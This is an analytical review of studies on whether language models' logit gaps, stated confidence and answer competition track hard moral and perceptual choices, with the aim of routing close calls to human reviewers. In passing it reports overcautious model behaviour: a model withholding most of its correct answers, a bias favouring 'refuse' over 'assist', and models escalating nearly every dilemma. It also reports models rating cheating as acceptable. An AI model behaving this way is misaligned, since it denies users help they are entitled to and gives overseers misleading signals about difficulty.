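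Unlike a probability gap, an accumulator can therefore distinguish two strong rival considerations from two weak ones. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. Logits of 12 and 11.6 give the same 60 to 40 split as logits of 2 and 1.6. A near tie can occur when the mother's child faces two powerful duties, or when a person choosing between two brands of rice doesn't care about either.

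Reading the raw logits instead of the probabilities would not solve this. Ordinary next-token training scores a model only on its probabilities, so it doesn't push the overall level of the logits to reflect how much is at stake. If only the two options' logits rise, their combined probability does increase, but the earlier examples of refusals and failed formats show that this combined probability mainly indicates whether the model is about to answer in the required form. A system that should send agonising choices to a reviewer and let trivial ones through needs a separate measure of the stakes.

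### Confidence when only you know what you want

An experimenter can't look up the right answer to a choice between snacks, so these choices are a closer parallel to moral choices than judgements about grey patches are. In *Confidence in value-based choice*, De Martino, Fleming and colleagues had 20 hungry people choose between pairs of snacks in a brain scanner and rate their confidence after each choice. The participants then bid for every snack under rules that rewarded honest bids. The researchers counted a choice as accurate if the person had picked the snack they bid more for.

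The difference between the two bids explained only 17.7% of the variation in confidence, on average. The rest was not just noise in the ratings, because choices matched the bids better when confidence was high, and confidence predicted changes of mind. Each pair appeared twice, and people reversed 14.7% of their choices the second time. Their initial confidence in those choices averaged 211, against 340 for choices they repeated. De Martino and colleagues explain this with a race model, in which random variation can produce a clear win on one occasion and a narrow win on another, even when the difference in value between the two snacks is the same.

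Researchers can test confidence on moral questions without an answer key by checking whether low confidence predicts that someone will answer differently next time. However, this only tests whether answers are stable. A person who refuses the mother ten times out of ten might be mistaken every time.

Human confidence is also an imperfect measure of how close two options are in value. In *Sources of confidence in value-based choice* (Brus, Aebersold and colleagues, 2021), 33 people rated foods twice and then chose between them. The study used consistency with the ratings in place of correctness. Confidence followed a folded X pattern, in which it rose with the difference in value on consistent choices and fell on inconsistent ones. But people were also more confident when they liked both foods a lot, even though they chose no more consistently. And variation between a person's two ratings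 of the same food made their choices less consistent but no less confident. So a language model whose answer probabilities matched human confidence perfectly would also reproduce these errors.

### Moral conflict and slow answers

Research on moral choice often uses dilemmas, which makes it hard to separate the effect of morality from the effect of conflict. *Conflict in moral and nonmoral decision making* (Gautheron, Quinton and Smeding, 2024) varied the two independently. Its 42 undergraduate participants read short descriptions of actions, some moral ("vandalize a park") and some not ("write an email"), each paired with gaining or losing €1 or €100. They moved a slider between "Not at all" and "Absolutely" to show whether they would do the action. A trial counted as conflicted when the gain or loss went against the student's usual attitude to the action, for example when they would be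 paid for something they would rather not do.

Conflict moved answers towards the middle. On a scale from 1 (the extreme on the student's usual side) to −1 (the opposite extreme), the average answer was 0.68 without conflict and 0.23 with it. When €100 favoured the other side, the average was still 0.38 for moral actions, but for nonmoral ones it was −0.26, on the side the money favoured. More conflict, meaning a stronger opposing reason, therefore did not always make the decision closer.

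Conflicted decisions also took longer (2.55 seconds against 2.34), but moral decisions were not reliably slower than nonmoral ones. Averaged over trials, the cursor left the centre after about 35% of the decision time for moral actions and 55% for nonmoral ones, which Gautheron and colleagues take as a sign that people process moral content earlier. The method complicates this result, because the slider shrank unless the mouse kept moving. Students often wiggled the mouse to gain time, so the researchers excluded 35% of trials from the movement analysis.

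To explain the results, Gautheron and colleagues simulated a row of units, each standing for a point on the answer scale. The action excites units around one point, and the money excites units around another. Active units excite their neighbours and suppress the rest until a single peak of activity remains. If the two inputs are close together, the peak can settle between them as a compromise. They compared a version that made the moral input 2.5 times as strong with one that delayed the nonmoral input. They concluded that the delay reproduced the human patterns better, although its typical error on final answers was larger (0.28 against 0.16, on a scale 2 units wide). The evidence for either mechanism is weak. The experiment also set morality against money, whereas the example of the mother's child has moral reasons on both sides.

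Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, studied conflicts with moral reasons on both sides. Their data come from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide self-driving-car dilemmas like those Kwon and colleagues later gave to language models. They estimated how much each person valued features such as youth or being a doctor, and calculated the probability p that the person would choose to swerve. They defined certainty as |p − 0.5|, which is half the margin between the probabilities of the two choices. Across 22,451 judgements by 1,727 people in the US, people took longer to respond when certainty was lower.

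This is the closest human parallel to answer competition on moral questions, but slow responses have several possible causes. Some Moral Machine scenarios have more characters to take in than others. Visitors could also leave and come back, so Kim and colleagues discarded responses that took more than 120 seconds, though that limit still allows for a good deal of distraction. Cautious people are slow even when they have a clear preference. The certainty scores are also uncertain, because nobody asked the respondents how sure they were. A p near 0.5 can mean that a person was torn or that the statistical model failed to capture something the person cared about.

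### Why people decline to choose

When people can decline to choose between two options, their refusals don't behave like ties. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. One group of 60 had to choose a patient, while another group of 62 could also flip a coin. Over 15 questions, the group with the coin option cast 581 votes for the more popular patient in each pair, 74 for the other patient and 275 for the coin. The group without it cast 751 votes for the more popular patient and 149 for the other.

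If a coin flip meant that the patients seemed equal, it should count as half a vote for each. The popular patients would then have 77% of the votes in the first group, but they had 83% in the group that had to choose. Discarding the coin flips gives 89%, which is too high. To match the second group, about 71% of the coin flips would have to become votes for the popular patient. Many people who preferred not to choose therefore seem to have leaned towards one patient, and would have picked that patient if forced to. In one example from McElfresh and colleagues, two patients are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. Most people flip a coin if they can, but under a forced choice they overwhelmingly favour the lighter drinker, so a check for near ties in the forced answers would not flag this question.

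McElfresh and colleagues turn several explanations of indecision into formulas. In each model, the patients have values u₁ and u₂, each of the three responses gets a score, and softmax converts the scores to probabilities. In the "too similar" model, Min-δ, the patients' scores are u₁ − u₂ and u₂ − u₁, and the coin has a fixed score, λ. In the "both deserve it" model, Max-U, the patients' scores are u₁ and u₂, and the coin's score is twice the lower value, minus λ, so the coin scores well only if both patients have a strong claim.

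The table shows two pairs of equally matched patients, with λ set to 1 in the "too similar" model and 4 in the other.

| Value of each patient's claim | Coin flips if "too similar" | Coin flips if "both deserve it" | Softmax over the patients alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 58% | 2% | 50/50 |
| 5 and 5 | 58% | 58% | 50/50 |

Softmax over the two patients can't separate the rows because it depends only on the difference between the logits, not on how large they are. Under "both deserve it", adding the coin as a third response does separate them, because raising both claims by one point raises the coin's score by two. This is an argument for giving a language model an explicit way to decline.

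McElfresh and colleagues link the "too similar" model to Chang's idea of parity. In both, improving one option slightly need not end the indecision. But in the model, one option still has the higher value and the person doesn't act on so small a gap, whereas Chang holds that neither option is better. We can't tell which description is right by counting how often people flip a coin.

In a second study, people made 40 choices each, and the researchers fitted the models to half of each person's answers and tested them on the other half. Of the 106 people who used the coin at least once, "too similar" was the best fit for 29, "both deserve it" for 22, and a neural network that doesn't explain indecision for 30. For another 11, the best fit was a rule of flipping the coin when the patients were very different, which McElfresh and colleagues find counterintuitive. The models were fitted to only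 20 answers per person, so some of these best fits are probably due to chance. No one was best fitted by a model in which people are indecisive unless one patient is better on every feature. This counts against one simple idea of moral conflict, though other versions might do better.

In a second group of 132 people, who had to choose because they couldn't flip a coin, the "both deserve it" model was the best fit for only one person. People may reason differently when they can't decline, or the researchers' assumption about how indecisive people handle a forced choice may be wrong. McElfresh and colleagues say they can't tell which from their data.

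## Whether the logit gap behaves like confidence when there is a right answer

In signal detection theory, one noisy quantity determines both which answer a person gives and how confident they should be. Kumaran and colleagues used questions with known answers to test whether a language model's logit difference plays the same role. The logit gap is the absolute value of this difference.

### The tasks and the tests

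Three of the tasks used pictures. In the contrast task, the model saw two patches of visual noise and chose the one with higher contrast. In the size task, it saw two circles, one above the other, and chose the larger. In the shape task, it judged whether a rounded rectangle was more angular or more round. The researchers could control how strong the evidence was in each picture. In a fourth task, the model had to say from memory which of two cities had more people, and the ratio of the populations measured the strength of the evidence.

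Three small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 12B, answered immediately. The fourth, Google's Gemini Flash 3, reasons before it answers, so its answer token is nearly certain by the time it finishes reasoning. Kumaran and colleagues therefore cut off its reasoning at 90% of its length and read the logits there. Only Qwen and Gemma 3 did the city task, and Gemini did only the contrast task out of these four tasks.

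A person who sees the same two patches twice may give different answers because neurons are noisy, but these models compute the same logits for the same image every time. To get variation, the researchers made many images with equally strong evidence and changed details that shouldn't matter, such as the random pattern in a patch or the position of a circle. This is a reasonable substitute for neural noise, although a model that gets one of these images wrong will get it wrong every time.

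If the logit difference works like the noisy evidence in the theory, four things should happen:

- The model chooses an answer more often as the evidence for it gets stronger.
- The signed logit difference rises with the evidence.
- Among images with equally strong evidence, answers with a larger gap are right more often.
- As the evidence gets stronger, the gap grows on correct answers and shrinks on errors, which is the folded X.

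Almost any score that follows the evidence would produce the rising choices and the rising logit difference. The equal-strength comparison and the folded X are harder tests to pass because they depend on how the gap varies from image to image.

### What the gap predicted

Qwen passed all four tests on all three picture tasks. On the contrast task, the logit gap rose with the strength of the evidence for correct answers (slope +8.08) and fell for errors (slope −1.11). The table shows how well the strength of the evidence and the gap separated right answers from wrong ones.

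| Model and task | AUROC, strength of evidence | AUROC, logit gap | AUROC, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, contrast | 0.864 | 0.907 | 0.926 |
| Gemma 3, contrast | 0.881 | 0.900 | 0.914 |
| Gemma 3, size | 0.612 | 0.664 | 0.675 |
| Gemma 3, shape | 0.740 | 0.771 | 0.810 |
| Gemma 4, contrast | 0.952 | 0.958 | 0.970 |
| Gemma 4, shape | 0.908 | 0.815 | 0.922 |

In every row, the gap and the strength of the evidence together predict the model's errors better than the strength of the evidence alone. The gap therefore helps identify which particular images the model misread, which an experimenter could not work out from the difficulty setting. In the last row, though, the gap is clearly a weaker predictor than the strength of the evidence.

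The folded X appeared in every combination of model and task that Kumaran and colleagues analysed except Gemma 3 on contrast, where the gap on errors stayed flat instead of falling. They excluded Gemma 4 on the size task because it was right only 50.9% of the time and mostly repeated one answer. That is reasonable for studying what the gap represents, but a system that decides which answers to send for review can't exclude the questions on which a model is badly biased.

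The city task is closest to a moral question because the model has to weigh things it has read about. Qwen was right on 61.8% of pairs and still passed both harder tests. But the gap's AUROC was only 0.59 for Qwen and for Gemma 3, so a signal can have the shape the theory predicts and still be of little practical use.

### Ties in the wrong place

On the fitted curve, Qwen answered "below" only 12.5% of the time when the two circles were the same size. The lower circle had to be about 6% wider before the model chose each answer equally often. In the city task, the model chose each answer equally often when the city listed as option A had only 58% as many people as the other.

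A simple formula shows why this matters for a rule that looks for near ties. Suppose that

logit difference = a × evidence + b

where b is a fixed bias towards one answer. If a is 1 and b is 3, a perfectly balanced case gets a 95 to 5 split, and the model reaches a tie only when the evidence is 3 units in favour of the other answer. The rule would flag a fairly clear case and pass the balanced one. Temperature scaling doesn't help, because it leaves the tie where it was. The remedy is to subtract b, for which someone must know what a balanced case looks like. Swapping the order of the options exposes a bias towards a position or a letter, but a habit of preferring "refuse" to "assist" would survive the swap.

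The distortion can be large. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gave two small OpenAI models evidence about which of three states held, in scenarios where the true probabilities could be calculated exactly. The correlation between the entropy of the raw answer probabilities and the true entropy was about −0.001. It rose to 0.742 after a correction, fitted on 240 scenarios, that stretched and shifted the log ratios between answers. *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026) reports a scenario in which the models put nearly all their probability on one state while the correct calculation favoured another. A similar correction removed most of that error. So the logits can contain information about uncertainty that raw near ties don't reveal, but extracting it took a set of cases with known probabilities,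 and no such set exists for assisted dying.

Qwen had a related problem when using its own confidence, because it could rank its answers but could not place a cut-off. After the contrast task, Kumaran and colleagues showed the model each of its answers again and told it to withhold any that it thought had less than a 60% chance of being right. It withheld 87.7% of them, although 91.2% of the withheld answers were right. The answers it did give were right 99.95% of the time. A smaller gap made withholding more likely, and the gap predicted the decision better than the strength of the evidence did (AUROC 0.840 against 0.796). Kumaran and colleagues call the policy near-optimal because, given how many answers the model withheld, it chose nearly the right ones. But applying the 60% threshold literally would have meant withholding far fewer. Anyone using the gap without an answer key has the same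 difficulty placing a cut-off.

### Where the tests stop working

For a harder visual test, Kumaran and colleagues applied varying amounts of blur to images from CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of coloured objects. Qwen and Gemini had to say whether two groups contained the same number of objects, or whether a certain kind of object was present. The gap still helped to predict correct answers, raising AUROC by 0.029 to 0.072 over blur alone. The folded X disappeared, because as the images got sharper, the gap on errors stayed roughly flat in three of the four comparisons and rose slightly in the fourth, Qwen's counting task. Qwen tended to say yes, so the analysis of Qwen covers only questions whose right answer was yes.

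Kumaran and colleagues don't count this as a failure of their account. Predicting a folded X requires knowing how blur should change the evidence inside the model, and nobody knows that, because blur removes information without favouring either answer. The argument is sound, but it makes the theory very hard to refute outside simple tasks. It applies equally to ethics, where nobody knows how the considerations in a case should add up.

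Having a precise scale for the evidence doesn't guarantee a good result either. In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) showed seven models a series of letters, one per turn of a conversation, and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. The difference between the two counts exactly measures the evidence. When the models answered immediately, they gave far too much weight to the last few letters, and the probability they assigned to the right answer was often no better than a guess. When they reasoned first, they weighted the letters nearly equally. In another experiment, the models played ten rounds without reasoning, with feedback after each on whether they had been right. Their entropy fell over the rounds, meaning the answers competed less, but the models did worse. In the mother's case, the facts would also be scattered through a conversation, and a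 model might give too much weight to the last one mentioned.

### What a model says about its confidence

Asking the model how sure it is would be simpler than measuring the logit gap. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compared models' stated confidence with their token probabilities on multiple-choice questions. Four models that don't reason before answering, including GPT-4o, answered each question and rated their confidence. Later they saw their answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". They had not been told about this choice when they gave their ratings.

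Token probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, depending on the model and the question set, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for verbal confidence. Verbal confidence was better at predicting whether the model would later stand by its answer than whether the answer was right, typically by 0.13 for ratings on a labelled scale. Token probabilities predicted both about equally well.

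The verbal result has two possible explanations. Verbal confidence could be a rough estimate of correctness, with the model later withholding answers whose estimate falls below a cut-off. The estimate would then predict the model's decisions better than it predicts correctness, because the decisions depend on it. Or verbal confidence could also contain something unrelated to correctness that affects whether the model stands by an answer.

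To tell these apart, Kumaran removed the part of verbal confidence that token probabilities could predict and examined what was left. The remainder predicted the later decision with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its AUROC for correctness was 0.49, no better than guessing. This suggests that verbal confidence is more than a rough estimate of correctness, because otherwise the remainder should be mostly noise. When Kumaran reversed the procedure, the part of the token probabilities that verbal confidence could not predict had an AUROC of 0.69 for correctness and 0.63 for the decision.

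This supports a separate component but doesn't settle what that component is. The model rates its confidence after it has answered, and it makes its later decision with the same answer in view. The rating and the decision might both reflect a second, poor assessment of whether the answer is right. Kumaran accepts that verbal confidence may still be a form of confidence, but argues that it reflects the model's commitment to its answer more than whether the answer is true.

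The models' internal activity supports the same conclusion. Kumaran trained simple classifiers on activations recorded just after Gemma 4 31B had answered, before it was told to choose between standing by the answer and withholding it. One classifier predicted that later choice with an AUROC of 0.94, while another predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of 0.66. The two classifiers relied on almost unrelated patterns. Kumaran then added to the model's activations a pattern associated with low verbal confidence, after removing whatever it shared with the pattern for token probabilities, and the model withheld more answers. Adding the pattern for token probabilities alone also changed how often the model withheld answers. So both patterns seem to influence the decision, at least in this model. In Gemma 3, the two patterns were too similar to separate.

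In models that reason before answering, token probabilities no longer predict correctness better than verbal confidence overall. Verbal confidence was the better predictor in four of seven combinations of model and question set. Kumaran attributes this to the model's uncertainty being spread through its reasoning. Verbal confidence still predicted the model's decision better than it predicted whether the answer was correct in 15 of 16 combinations. None of these questions was moral, but if the pattern carries over to moral questions, asking a model how sure it is that refusing the mother is right would mostly reveal whether it will keep refusing.

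### Known chances

The studies so far test whether a larger gap goes with a better answer. A near-tie rule also requires the model to assign similar probabilities to outcomes that really are about equally likely, which researchers can test with games of chance.

In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) described a bag of 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones and asked models for the colour of a marble drawn blindly. The chance of red is 50.3%, but GPT-4o gave it a probability of 99.7%. Unlike the coin-flip requests, these prompts included an instruction to match the numbers. Some models ignored the numbers. GPT-4o-mini often chose the colour listed first, and Llama-3.1-8B often chose the one listed second. Training the models to follow instructions raised the total probability they gave to the listed colours, but also concentrated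 too much of it on one colour.

GPT-4o's 99.7% is a terrible forecast of drawing red, but it is reasonable as confidence that red is the better guess, which it is by one marble. The contrast task rewards this kind of confidence, since the patch with slightly more contrast is the right answer. Likewise, if the reasons in a dilemma slightly favoured refusing, a model could be sure that refusing was better supported and show no competition between the answers. That might satisfy someone who wants to know which option is better supported, but not someone who wants close calls sent to a person.

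*Certain but not Probable*, which found the near-certain coin flips, also reports that GPT-4.1, when asked to roll a die, put 92% of its probability on "4" even if the prompt called the die fair. Both models in the study could explain the correct odds in conversation, but their token probabilities did not match those odds.

These are older models, and newer ones often don't expose their token probabilities. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 recent systems on the probabilities they report, which are a different signal from the logits behind an answer. The systems read short memos and gave the chance of an outcome, such as a paper under review being accepted. An artificial rule with some hidden inputs generated the outcomes, so the true chance was known for every memo.

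More information did not reliably make the models' probabilities more accurate. Dai and colleagues measured error as the KL divergence from the true probability. In the peer-review task, GPT-5.6 Luna's error rose from 0.20 with no examples to 0.41 with 50 examples of memos and their outcomes. If the true chance were 50%, those errors would be equivalent to reporting about 79% and 87%. The error of Jev, a "decision model" built to return probabilities for a fixed set of options, fell from 0.25 to 0.20. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) gives a reason to expect poor calibration from ordinary chatbots: neither next-token training nor preference training requires the probability of an answer to match how often it is right. Jev's makers train it for calibration. To do the same for moral questions, a developer would have to decide what the probabilities should match.

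### A graded moral experiment

Nobody has run the four tests on a moral question. The experimenter must be able to adjust the evidence in steps, and each step must have a right answer. Moral questions meet neither requirement. The closest substitute would be to vary one trade-off gradually and use people's choices as the scale.

The choice between kidney patients that McElfresh and colleagues gave to people would suit this. Suppose one patient is 30 and has no young dependents. The other has two, and is 30 in the first version, 35 in the next, and so on up to 75. Most people would probably choose the parent at 30, and fewer would as the parent's age rose. If 400 people answered each version, with nobody seeing more than one, the share h choosing the parent would have a typical error of 2.5 percentage points near an even split. The scale would be

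evidence for the parent = ln(h / (1 − h))

which is 0 when people split evenly, 0.4 at 60% and 2.9 at 95%.

The model would then answer perhaps 200 variants of each version, with different names, wording, letters and order of patients. These variants would serve the same purpose as the varied noise patches, so a separate group of people should first confirm that the changes don't affect human choices. The experimenter would check whether the model's logit difference follows the scale and crosses zero near the even split. Counting the majority's choice as correct, the experimenter could also check whether a larger gap predicts agreement with the majority within each version, and whether the folded X appears.

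A bad result would be easier to interpret than a good one. If the model put 95% probability on choosing one patient at the age where people split evenly, or if its choice changed when the patients' names did, near ties would be a poor way to find hard cases of this kind. But a model could pass every test by learning what most people say, and the majority may be wrong.

The scale is also open to question. The share could fall smoothly with age even if nobody found the choice difficult, because people might have firm cut-offs at different ages. An even split matters most for deferral, but it has no majority, so neither the equal-strength test nor the folded X can produce a score there.

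Another problem is that a model could fail to follow the human scale because it has a principled view, such as that the younger patient should always come first, without being confused or badly calibrated. One response would be to measure each version's distance from the model's own switching point. Kumaran and colleagues did this in the shape task, using each model's own boundary between angular and round, which was very different for Qwen and Gemma 3. But a "correct" answer then means only that the model agrees with its own usual boundary, so on the kidney question the test would measure consistency.

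If the folded X did not appear, it would be hard to say why. Kumaran and colleagues imagine a memory test in which a model must say which of two items it saw more often during the experiment, but can't separate that from how familiar the items already were. The model could weigh its evidence perfectly and still fail, because the experimenter is measuring something else. Similarly, a model choosing between patients might respond to how often its training text sympathises with young parents.

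Even if the logit gap works on the kidney dilemma, it might not work on others. Gemma 4's gap had an AUROC of 0.958 on contrast but 0.815 on shape, even though both are simple judgements about pictures. The mother's request differs from a choice between two patients in far more ways than those two tasks differ from each other, so testing the gap on it would need separate graded versions and a separate human panel.

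## Whether competition rises on contested dilemmas

Nobody has run that graded experiment, but researchers have asked the simpler question of whether a model's answers compete more on moral questions that divide people than on questions that don't. In the 2023 survey by Scherrer and colleagues, they usually did. In the 2025 study by Kwon and colleagues, most models were about as sure on a kind of dilemma that divides people as on a kind that doesn't. The questions that don't divide people were very different in the two studies, which may explain much of the difference in results.

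### Clear and ambiguous scenarios

Scherrer and colleagues tested 28 models on their 687 clear and 680 ambiguous scenarios, using six question forms. The models came from seven companies and ranged from one with 80 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to GPT-4. Most models gave nearly all their probability to the commonsense action on the clear scenarios, and most were uncertain on the ambiguous ones. Competition therefore rose on the ambiguous scenarios for a typical model of 2023.

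There were exceptions in both directions. Six of the smallest models were uncertain even on clear scenarios. Three of these, all from OpenAI, mostly answered firmly within each question form but gave different answers when the order or template changed. The other three gave similar answers across forms but were unsure within each one.

Seven models gave unexpectedly firm answers on the ambiguous scenarios: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, text-davinci-003, two versions of Claude, PaLM 2 and Flan-T5-XL. Their marginal entropy averaged 0.7 bits, roughly an 80/20 split. This group, in which the signal was weakest, included the strongest models of the time, and all but Flan-T5-XL were available only through a company's interface.

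An average of 0.7 bits can come from very different patterns. A model could split about 80/20 on every scenario, or it could be exactly tied on 70% of scenarios and certain on the rest. A rule that flagged anything above 0.9 bits would catch none of the ambiguous scenarios for the first model and 70% of them for the second.

Four of the firm models (GPT-4, both Claudes and PaLM 2) also tended to favor the same answers. Across the ambiguous scenarios, any two of them correlated at 0.75 or higher, while none correlated above 0.28 with any model in the group that contained all the open models. If their firmness were arbitrary, they would not agree so closely. Their agreement also means that checking one of the four against another would rarely reveal that a question is contested.

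Some of the firmness may be justified, because the researchers used their own judgement to label scenarios "ambiguous", and some of these may not be dilemmas. For example, one is about paying a friend to write your final paper, and another is about whether to expose an employer who uses banned pesticides.

The two sets also differ in ways unrelated to ethics. The ambiguous descriptions average 36 words and the clear ones 15. GPT-4 wrote the clear scenarios, and an older model wrote most of the ambiguous ones. Some of the rise in competition could therefore come from length or style. A better comparison would use matched pairs, such as the mother's request for help to die and an equally long scenario in which she asks for help to sit up.

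Low competition on a clear question doesn't guarantee a good answer either. In each of three scenarios about cheating at sport or cards, at least seven of the 28 models gave cheating a probability of 75% or more. A check for near ties would not flag those answers.

### What preference training changes

Scherrer and colleagues suggest that preference training gave the firm models leanings that carried over to ambiguous questions. The open models had learned only from collections of academic tasks, and most were less firm. But Flan-T5-XL was firm without preference training. The firm models were also large for their families, so size could explain part of the result.

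Preference training could reduce competition in two ways. It could multiply every logit difference by the same factor, which would make the probabilities more extreme. The same cases would still be closest to a tie, so a lower cut-off for deferral would still find them. Or it could add a fixed bias towards caution. Ties would then occur on the wrong cases, as they did with Qwen's bias when it compared circles, and no cut-off could correct this.

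Later work has found signs of both effects. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed two families of open models through successive stages of training. After learning to predict text, the models were trained on example answers, then on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). One family also had a stage that rewarded answers a program can check. First-token probabilities became more concentrated at each stage. However, the study is about false factual answers, and the probabilities began to concentrate before preference training.

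*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) used moral scenarios to try to separate sharpening from a change of direction. When models had to act and nothing in the prompt pressed them to break a rule, their lean towards the rule-breaking option grew from 0.021 to 0.033 at the DPO stage. This small increase remained after a correction for the overall scale of the model's outputs, so sharpening alone doesn't explain it. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) found that DPO usually moved models' moral reasoning towards rules, although the smallest model moved the other way.

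These results make the hypothesis plausible but don't test it directly. A direct test would require giving the same model clear and ambiguous scenarios at every stage and checking whether competition falls faster on the ambiguous ones.

### Newer models and the missing AUROC

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own* (2025) applied the same marginal entropy measure to Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and o3. Each model answered each scenario six times. All four were generally consistent, though o3 varied the most. The prompt called for a clear stance, which may have reduced variation in their answers.

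Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) provide the most useful update in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* They reran the 2023 scenarios on four newer models, reading the answer probabilities directly and averaging over both orders of the options. Their results cover scenarios in which one action follows a moral rule and the other breaks it. The table shows the average probability of the rule-following action before they added any distracting material.

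| Model | Ambiguous scenarios | Clear scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56.1% | 96.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 63.8% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 63.9% | 98.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.9% | 99.8% |

The clear column does show low competition. The average entropy over a set of scenarios can't exceed the entropy of the average probability, so on the clear scenarios it was at most 0.02 bits for GPT-4.1 and 0.23 bits for Llama.

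The ambiguous column is much less informative. GPT-4.1 could have reached 70.9% by splitting about 71 to 29 on every scenario. It could also have been certain in every scenario, favoring the rule in about 71% of them and rejecting it in the rest. In the first case, competition would separate ambiguous scenarios from clear ones with an AUROC above 0.99. In the second, the AUROC might be no better than guessing.

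No published study appears to report an AUROC for how well answer competition separates contested moral questions from clear ones. It would be easy to calculate, since Scherrer and colleagues released their scenarios and the models' responses, and Shaw and colleagues released their data and code. If the AUROC were high, researchers would still need to check whether the differences in length and style between the two sets of questions explain it.

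Some evidence suggests that near-certain moral verdicts are common. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) measured verdicts as a logit difference between "acceptable" and "unacceptable" words, and found that "acceptable" had a probability below 0.1 in 59% of examples. But a benchmark with many plainly wrong acts would produce the same figure, so this result doesn't show how models treat contested acts.

### Nine kinds of fatal choice

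Kwon and colleagues avoided most of the problems with length and style because their brake-failure scenarios share one template. Each of nine sets of 1,000 scenarios isolates one moral dimension:

- more lives or fewer
- younger or older people
- fit or unfit people
- men or women
- high or low social status
- humans or pets
- pedestrians or passengers
- people obeying or breaking the law
- swerving or staying on course

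Across 32 open models, confidence varied more between models than between dimensions. Most Gemma models were confident whatever the dilemma, while Llama models tended to be less confident. In a few models, such as the very small Qwen3-0.6B, confidence did vary a lot between dimensions.

Using the same threshold for every model would therefore mostly flag certain models rather than certain questions. Suppose one model typically splits 95 to 5 between two answers and another splits 60 to 40. An entropy cut-off of 0.9 bits would flag almost none of the first model's answers for review and almost all of the second's, even on identical questions. A company that kept the same cut-off when it switched models could lose its safeguard.

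Setting a separate cut-off for each model, such as its closest 5% of cases, solves that problem, but reviewers could still spend much of their time on choices that most people find easier. People in the original Moral Machine experiment strongly preferred to save more lives, but had no such clear preference between swerving and staying on course. Most of the language models were about equally confident on both kinds of question. If a model's confidence is also distributed similarly on both, its closest 5% will contain as many questions about the number of lives as about swerving.

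This comparison has its own limits. The human figures are averages, so a weak overall preference about swerving could come from people with firm but opposite views. Averaging over 1,000 scenarios could also hide competition in the cases people find hardest. And the confidence measure does not account for which option a model chose, so a model that habitually answered "Case 1" would show equally strong confidence on every dimension.

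Saving more lives wasn't an easy question for every model either. Qwen3-8B tended to favour saving fewer people, so its confidence on that dimension can't serve as a benchmark.

Different easy questions could explain why these results differ from the 2023 survey's. Many of the survey's clear scenarios set a harmless action against a harmful one, such as braking or running someone over. In the car scenarios, a person or a pet nearly always dies. Models may be good at identifying a plainly wrong option but poor at judging which of two terrible choices people would find harder. A deferral system needs the second ability more, because few people would ask for help when one option is plainly wrong.

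A model's familiarity with a dilemma could also matter. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) prefers the 2023 scenarios to trolley problems because people have discussed the latter so widely online that models may have memorised answers. A memorised answer could produce high confidence whether or not people agree with it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier Moral Machine replication in which larger models came close to average human preferences but expressed them almost deterministically.

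Models behave very differently when they can hand the decision over. In *Act or Escalate?* (2026), six models escalated between 68% and 100% of Moral Machine dilemmas. The study treats this as appropriate uncertainty, but a model that escalates every case doesn't help a reviewer find the difficult ones. It may have learned that such dilemmas call for caution without distinguishing between them.

### What happened when researchers added noise

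Kwon and colleagues then used dropout to try to make the models less overconfident. Attention weights determine how much each earlier word influences a language model's calculations, and dropout sets some of those weights, chosen at random, to zero. Developers normally use dropout only in training, but Kwon and colleagues kept it on while the models answered, at a rate of 5% or 10%.

Total entropy rose, but conditional entropy, the average entropy within individual scenarios, hardly changed. Mutual information, the difference between the two, accounted for nearly all of the increase. So although Kwon and colleagues describe the effect as reducing overconfidence, the average decision was about as uncertain as before.

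For example, a model might give Case 1 a probability of 90% in every scenario, so its total and conditional entropy are both 0.47 bits. After dropout, it might give Case 1 a probability of 90% in half the scenarios and 10% in the other half. Its average probability for Case 1 is now 50%, which raises total entropy to 1 bit, but conditional entropy is still 0.47 bits because no individual decision is closer to a tie.

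The extra 0.53 bits could mean that the model has started to respond to the people in each scenario, perhaps because dropout disrupted a tendency to choose Case 1. Random noise could also produce them. If each scenario is run once and noise pushes half the answers towards Case 1 and half towards Case 2, the formula counts that variation as information about the scenarios. Running every scenario many times and averaging its probabilities before applying the formula would separate the two explanations.

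Dropout also brought most models closer to average human preferences. For each dimension, a number shows how much a feature, such as being young, changes the chance of being spared. The distance between a model and people is

distance = √(sum over nine dimensions of (human effect − model effect)²)

Llama-3.1-70B's distance from people fell from 0.703 to 0.550 at 10% dropout. Of the 32 models, 24 moved closer to people, one stayed the same and seven moved further away, including Qwen2.5-14B, which went from 0.958 to 1.066. The size of the improvement also depended on how the options were labelled. Llama-3.2-3B's gain shrank from 0.28 to 0.11 when the options were "A" and "B" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2".

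A smaller distance doesn't show that a model has become uncertain about the right cases. Suppose people's effect is 0.5 for saving more lives and 0.1 for staying on course, while a model's effects are 0.9 and 0.5. The distance over these two dimensions is 0.57. Now replace 40% of the model's answers, chosen at random, with coin flips. Its effects shrink to 0.54 and 0.30, and the distance falls to 0.20. The model looks much more human by this measure, even though the coin flips were unrelated to which dilemmas were difficult.

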